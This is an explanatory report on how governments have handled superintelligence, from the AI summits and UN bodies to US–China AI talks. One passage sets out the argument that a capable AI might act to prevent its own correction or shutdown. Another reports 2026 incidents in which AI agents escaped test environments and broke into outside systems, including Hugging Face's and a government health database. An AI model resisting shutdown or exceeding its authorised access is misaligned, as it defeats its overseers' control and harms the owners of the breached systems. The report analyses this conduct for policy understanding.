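# Superintelligence in high-level diplomacy: what governments have said, what they have agreed, and why leaders avoid binding commitments

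## What is superintelligence, and what counts as addressing it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For decades, it was discussed mostly by philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump used the phrase "super intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly and, two days later, at a summit in Washington with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Governments have also warned, in more general terms, about AI that people cannot control. No government has accepted a binding legal limit on building superintelligence.

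Whether a leader has "addressed" superintelligence depends on what the leader's words refer to and how binding they are. News reports are often unclear on both points, partly because the White House now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.

### Superintelligence, general intelligence and frontier AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of superintelligence in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The article also raised the problem of control. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that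 the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it, much as Good had, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman in only one domain. Bostrom's definition does not specify how the system works or whether it is conscious.

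Two related terms are easily confused with superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly what people can do across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is well above that level, although a system might move quickly from one to the other if Good was right about machines that improve machines. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. The term sets no fixed level of ability, so a model that counts as frontier one year will be ordinary in a later one.

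Proposed laws do not always distinguish superintelligence from AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Many researchers would call that AGI. The bill also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks. The first criterion concerns general ability and the second a specific danger, and a system could meet either one alone. An international agreement would also need to settle on a definition, because the definition determines what a ban would forbid.

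### Why it is a matter between states

One danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The argument is roughly that developers train AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up pursuing a goal they did not intend. If it is capable enough, it can work out that correction or shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal, and act to prevent both. This fault is manageable in a system weaker than its overseers, but may not be in one that outthinks them in every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

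Sceptics dispute several steps in this argument, especially the assumption that a highly capable system will have goals that are hard to change. But if the argument is right, borders would offer little protection, because software can copy itself across networks. Countries that had no part in building the system would also face the consequences, so every government would have a stake in what laboratories in other countries do.

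The other danger is that whoever builds superintelligence first could gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The leading state could use its AI to build better AI, extend its lead, and gain superior weapons, cyber operations and economic power before anyone caught up. A rival would have good reason to fear this even if the leader promised restraint. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump, from a Fox News report, expressing a version of this idea, "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

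The size of such an advantage is uncertain. Rivals can copy published methods, steal unpublished ones or hire the people who know them, and a lead of a few months may be too short to exploit. The winner also has to be able to control what it has built, a condition the slogan leaves out. A government that takes loss of control seriously has a reason to want everyone to slow down, including itself, while one that thinks mainly about advantage wants only its rivals to slow down.

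### What the White House means by "SI"

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that US documents would now use the term "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the term already meant intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump intended that meaning.

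Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed a week later, on 29 September, is much clearer. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". It then gives SI the definition that US law already had for AI: a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Spam filters, programs that suggest films and the most advanced AI models all meet that definition. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the government's terminology, but federal law will cover the same technologies as before unless Congress amends the statutes.

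A new definition may come, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft one for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That period ended at the end of November, but on 6 December Giella was still quoting the September wording as the definition in force.

SI formally includes superintelligence, but a leader can discuss SI at length, meaning chatbots in schools, chip exports or fraud, without mentioning machines that outthink people. The formal inclusion is also open to question, because the statutory definition refers to objectives that humans define, while the fear about superintelligence is that a system might pursue objectives no human chose. A lawyer could probably bring such a system under the definition, since people would have given it some objective at the start, but nobody wrote the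 text with that case in mind.

"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound identical in speech and are confused in print. On the day of the Washington summit, Trump posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic with Xi. The News International ran the story as *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026), and the single word suggests a far more dramatic agenda. American politicians also disagree on usage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. That is nearly the older meaning, and it conflicts with the order.

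A statement therefore bears on superintelligence if it concerns AI beyond human ability, people losing control of AI, or limits on developing such systems, whether or not it uses the word. A declaration on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI is closer to the subject than a speech that praises "super intelligence" but uses the term for better hospital software.

### Treaties, declarations and readouts

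How firmly a statement binds a government depends mostly on its legal status. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules, an agreement's title doesn't matter, so a "protocol" or an "exchange of notes" can be a treaty if the parties intend to take on legal obligations. A state that breaks a treaty breaks international law, which gives the other parties legal grounds to respond, for example by suspending their own obligations.

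A declaration usually records what governments believe or intend. They may take it seriously, and they can lose trust by ignoring it, but they break no legal duty by changing their minds. Diplomats often prefer declarations for that reason and because they can be made quickly, without a parliamentary vote.

A government that signs a treaty accepts the text and signals that it means to go further, but the state is normally not yet bound to carry the treaty out. Under the Vienna Convention, it must meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have agreed. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides. The treaty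 then enters into force when its own conditions are met, often a set number of ratifications. Some signed treaties fail to win approval at home. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. US presidents can, however, make some binding agreements without the two-thirds vote.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections, satellite images or data exchanges. It is separate from legal force, because states can make a legally binding commitment that nobody can check or allow checks on one that isn't binding.

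A readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting, is weaker than any of these. Each side writes its own and chooses what to include, and readouts are often the only public record of what two leaders discussed. In its fact sheet on the September summit, the White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American side's choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but did not say that China would adopt it. An agreement that appears in both readouts is reasonably safe to report as fact, while a point that only one side mentions is that side's account.

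### Five levels of diplomatic treatment

Diplomatic treatment of the subject can be sorted into five levels, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Naming the subject. A leader says publicly that it is on the agenda and promises nothing. Trump's post before the Washington summit belongs here. It called SI a big topic and added "I want to leave it exactly where it is", as The News International reported. Trump also wrote that the country's "guardrail" was the Department of Justice. Leaders use that word for almost any safeguard; here it meant prosecutors enforcing existing law.

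2. Stating a shared concern. Several governments put their names to the same description of a danger. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not agree to stop building any.

3. Opening a dialogue or an incident channel. Governments set up a regular meeting, or an agreed line for warning or questioning each other about a serious AI event. After the September summit the White House announced a US–China SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a channel for SI incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

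4. Making a political commitment. A government says what it will or will not do, without legal force. Dozens of states have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dates from 2023. They undertook, among other things, to be able to switch off military AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

5. Accepting a binding and verified commitment. States take on a legal obligation and let others check it. AI offers no example of a limit of this kind on superintelligence, so the illustration has to come from arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Level 5 needs both halves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system, and it therefore falls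 short.

The levels measure only firmness, so they don't show whether a text or agreement concerns superintelligence. The Bletchley text is weak but concerns the most capable models and mentions problems of control. The SI Dialogue is a level higher, yet its announced purpose could cover almost any AI product. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Both a laboratory's loss of control over a model and an ordinary cyberattack might count.

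Reaching one level also doesn't automatically lead to the next, because talks can either prepare for a commitment or replace one. Kratsios welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At least one of the two governments therefore accepted level 3 while warning against going much higher.

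## How have multilateral meetings dealt with superintelligence?

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI and have debated it repeatedly at the United Nations. None of the summit declarations contains the word "superintelligence". The 2023 and 2024 declarations describe AI that people might fail to control, while the later two concentrate on access, investment and growth. Attention to risk came later at the UN, where in September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

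### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments agreed that the substantial risks of frontier AI come from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means, roughly, that a system pursues what people want it to. They defined frontier AI mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones. This definition has no upper limit, so it would cover superintelligence, although the declaration does not mention it.

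Governments made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They accepted that those policies might differ between countries. They also said that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

The British government, which hosted the Bletchley meeting, told the UK Parliament in a statement that attendees had found misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. The statement is good evidence of what people discussed, but China and the other participants agreed only to the milder wording about "issues of control".

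South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a short declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement recognising that severe risks could come from a model able to "evade human oversight", for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. No other summit text describes loss of control so fully. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the ministers' statement.

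The ministers also agreed to develop proposals before the next summit for risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe unless developers took countermeasures. Sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and no government agreed to enforce the promise.

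The third meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, its effects on jobs, its energy use and the danger that a few companies will dominate the market. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and took note of the voluntary promises made there. They did not mention loss of control or adopt the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. France used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI.

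The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Because Britain objected partly to what the statement left out, the two refusals don't show a shared opposition to AI safety.

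India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The main themes were skills, access to computing power, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and trustworthy AI. Loss of control was not among them, and the initiatives attached to the declaration were voluntary. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could easily sign the declaration while holding that position because the declaration created no authority over anyone.

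Participation had roughly tripled since Bletchley, and the content on superintelligence had disappeared from the texts. The two trends are probably connected, because most of the newcomers have no frontier laboratory and worry more about being left without the technology than about a laboratory losing control of it. The US administration that had supported the safety agenda also left office in January 2025. The texts are limited evidence of what governments privately believe, because the host largely sets the agenda.

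At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France seated the heads of several AI companies with the leaders, but the leaders' AI commitments were mostly about protecting children, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Their other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

### The General Assembly and its new bodies

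The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, has adopted resolutions on AI, but these are recommendations without legal force. The United States led the first, adopted in March 2024, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Britain thanked the United States for it later that year (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). China led the next, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and its ambassador Fu Cong presented it in July (CGTN, *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA*, 2024). The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, neither of which concerns superintelligence.

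In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact and committed to closer cooperation on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments could discuss it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The founding resolution restricts both to non-military uses of AI, which excludes much of what would make superintelligence strategically important.

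The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In an interview before the Dialogue met, excerpted in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Ressa said that no single country could deal with the technology and asked whether the UN's members would act.

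The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the length of software task that AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may find that it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs deliberately recommended no policies, saying that recommendations would politicise the panel's scientific work.

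The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every UN member could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also attended. Safe AI and human oversight were on the agenda, but the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly describes a meeting about the risks of a widening gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else.

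The consultations before the meeting partly explain this. Tanner and colleagues reported that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few advanced chips and few trained engineers has good reason for that ranking. But if the majority sets the agenda, a forum of all states will tend to spend its time on access.

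The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its mandate, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is to exchange best practices and "build common approaches". The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has authorised none after that. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

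Leaders' interest in AI has grown quickly. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Just before the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

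### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal obligations on every state. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution.

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told members that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution could take decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concentrated on misuse and unpredictability. He said governments could not leave AI to companies alone and needed reliable ways of evaluating systems. The Council took no decision. It discussed AI again in December 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair.

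At the next session, on 24 September 2025, speakers discussed topics ranging from military uses of AI to dangers from AI itself. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted that politics and daily life were about to be "flooded with super-powerful AI", according to the United Nations account of the debate. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres renewed his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That December, four of the Council's 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and security. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*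 welcomed the statement, but the small number of signatories also shows how far the Council was from a common position.

The meeting of 23 September 2026 had a narrower subject and came after more concrete events. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the company's closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

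The incidents gave ambassadors documented cases of agents exceeding the limits their developers had set. None of these systems was superintelligent, however, and a five-day breach falls far short of a permanent loss of control.

France held the Council's presidency and invited Bengio and the chief executives of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Their requests were more limited than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported them in some detail:

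- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share warnings. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could be kept safe.
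- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify commitments.
- Delangue favoured openness, including mandatory sharing of full records of what agents had done. He warned against fear-based accounts of AI and thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would hold powerful AI while others did not.

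Amodei's proposal comes closest to a binding and verified commitment, but its example concerns a particular misuse. Xinhua did not report that any of the four asked for a ban on superintelligence. Bengio did call for governments to license frontier AI, and he rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc's report. The executives were asking governments to restrain a race in which they were themselves competing. They reply that a company that slows down alone mostly hands the lead to another. That may be true, but the argument less obviously applies if all the companies slow down together.

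The states disagreed more than the briefers did. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, includes statements by five of them. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks, and urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary called for safe systems, transparent companies and better preparation for accidents. Fu Cong, for China, asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments.

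Kratsios replied for the United States that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He then warned against a drift towards "global governance". Barrot's principle, by contrast, implies slowing down whenever safety research falls behind. The session was a briefing, so members did not have to negotiate over this difference.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's organisation

The United States has taken the same position since 2025 in the Security Council, in the vote on the scientific panel, in New Delhi and, most recently, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit, on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Trump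 spoke of "SI", which EconoTimes took to mean superintelligence. His own executive order uses the term for all AI, so the remark can't be read as a policy on superintelligence in particular.

Washington rejects international authority over AI, but it still attends the meetings, sometimes at a low level. At the Geneva Dialogue, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke for the United States. Washington also builds its own coalitions. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which Tanner and colleagues describe as pro-growth. The United States has not always taken this position, since the previous administration wrote the General Assembly's first AI resolution and signed at both Bletchley and Seoul.

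China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) writes that even Xi's stance contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". "Isolated" is a little strong, because Russia also wants controls to remain national. China has not said publicly what oversight of its own laboratories it would accept.

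China's main proposal is a new global AI cooperation organisation, which Premier Li Qiang suggested at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will likely be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, Tanner and colleagues reported. In Shanghai that month, Xi also called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and at APEC in November he urged countries to keep technology development open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

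An organisation of this kind could one day host negotiations on dangerous AI, but its stated purpose is closer to that of the Paris and New Delhi declarations. The United States is also unlikely to accept rules from a body that China founded and that would be based there. Governments that want chips, training and open models have an obvious reason to join, whatever they think about superintelligence. Meanwhile, Trump and Xi have dealt with AI incidents bilaterally.

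### What states have been willing to make binding

One treaty is devoted to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. Signing alone does not bind the United States to carry out the treaty.

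Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI throughout its life cycle is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer people remedies when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They report on their actions to a conference of the parties, but the convention has no inspectors.

The convention's exemptions are its most important provisions for superintelligence. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties can choose to apply the convention's obligations directly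 to private companies or take other measures to address those companies.

The convention would not apply to a superintelligence that a company trained under contract to a defence ministry. If the company trained it for itself, the research exemption would probably cover the work until tests began to threaten people's rights, and by then a dangerous system might already exist. The drafters were thinking of problems such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance, and the treaty may do a good deal to address them. States accepted obligations on AI after excluding the areas where they expect it to give them power over one another.

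Negotiations on autonomous weapons deal directly with one of those areas. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such a weapon can be quite simple, so the subject overlaps with superintelligence only on whether people remain in control. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013, under a convention that restricts particular conventional arms, such as blinding lasers. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block them.

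On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Drafting will have barely begun when Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty passes.

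The thirteen years of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. The comparison is imperfect, because armies already want autonomous weapons and can see what they would give up, whereas no army has a superintelligence. Still, the Geneva negotiators had the easier subject in one respect, because the machines they were discussing exist.

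### The main texts and meetings on the five-level scale

The levels run from 1 (naming the subject) to 5 (a binding and verified commitment). They measure only how firm a text is on whatever it covers.

| Text or meeting | Content on superintelligence or loss of control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues of control"; possible catastrophic harm | 2, with a promise of further meetings |
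| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Models that evade human oversight | 4, for the promise to work out risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | 2, on access and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | 2, with voluntary initiatives |
| General Assembly resolutions led by the US and China, 2024 | None | 2, on development and capacity |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | None | 4, on general cooperation |
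| Resolution creating the UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | None; non-military AI only | 3 |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Loss of control was the main subject | 1; no agreed text |
| Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | None in its publicly stated purpose | 3, as a standing forum |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None; exempts defence, national security and most research | Between 4 and 5: binding once ratified, but without inspections |
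| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Human control of weapons only | 3, as a mandate to draft rules |

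## What have the leaders of the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this is legally binding or limits how capable AI may become. American officials have also described understandings on "guardrails" and on military decisions, but neither appears in China's published account of the same meeting.

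### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called it "constructive", China Daily reported, but they issued no joint statement. In separate summaries, the Americans stressed their objections to misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese stressed their objections to US restrictions on their AI industry, which by then could not buy the most advanced American chips.

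The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included senior officials specialising in AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry led the other team, with support from the science ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done in earlier years.

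This mismatch made practical work difficult. If an American official asks how China tests a model for dangerous abilities, a diplomat who handles relations with North America probably can't answer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the stall at Geneva to the make-up of the delegations and recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. Better-matched delegations would still have faced the dispute over chips, which technical experts have no authority to settle.

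In August 2024, US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, in Beijing. China's press release suggested there would be a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Biden administration left office without holding one. The Geneva talks reached level 3 (dialogue) on the five-level scale, but they lasted one day.

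### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement. Only four months earlier, China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

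The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect missiles, assess an attack or suggest a response. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on an AI system's reading of the radar would still formally be in control. A commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and urges the two sides to identify red lines that both can accept. Neither government can check the other's compliance, because that would mean inspecting some of the other's most secret equipment.

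The promise was probably easy to make, since neither leader is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without human approval. It also bears on superintelligence only indirectly, because it restricts one use of AI without limiting how capable AI can become. Even if a human makes the decision, a system far more capable than people might be able to mislead that person.

The Lima affirmation barely qualifies as a political commitment (level 4), because affirming the need for something is weaker than promising to do it. It is still firmer than anything on AI that both governments have put in writing since.

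### Beijing, May 2026

The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while AI developed quickly and incidents involving frontier systems became more common.

AI returned to the agenda in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. A month later Trump travelled to Beijing, the first US president to visit China since 2017, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that before the summit analysts had raised fears about autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed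 bioweapons. Mythos was a concrete example of the cybersecurity risk, and the timing suggests that it helped bring the two governments back to the subject, though timing alone can't prove it.

On 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview from Beijing that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He added that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

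A protocol would normally set out procedures for particular situations, while a dialogue only requires officials to meet. Both sides confirmed the dialogue, but only Bessent spoke of a protocol, so the Beijing outcome counts as a promise to return to level 3.

Supporters of each country attributed the new talks to their own side's strength. Bessent thought the talks were possible because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Neither explanation depends on a shared fear of losing control of AI, and the two sides did not have to agree on a reason for the talks to go ahead with them.

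### The trade negotiators take over

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, discussed AI the weekend before September's Washington summit. Bessent called the meeting a success (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Chinese state media called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and treated them as part of the trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

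Trade officials were a practical choice for discussing the risks of frontier AI because the two countries' trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable way of working, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai written after the Beijing summit. The analysis predicted that AI talks would therefore lean towards trade matters, including export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander instead want to keep export controls, policy on open-source AI and access to American models out of the talks, and to limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiation.

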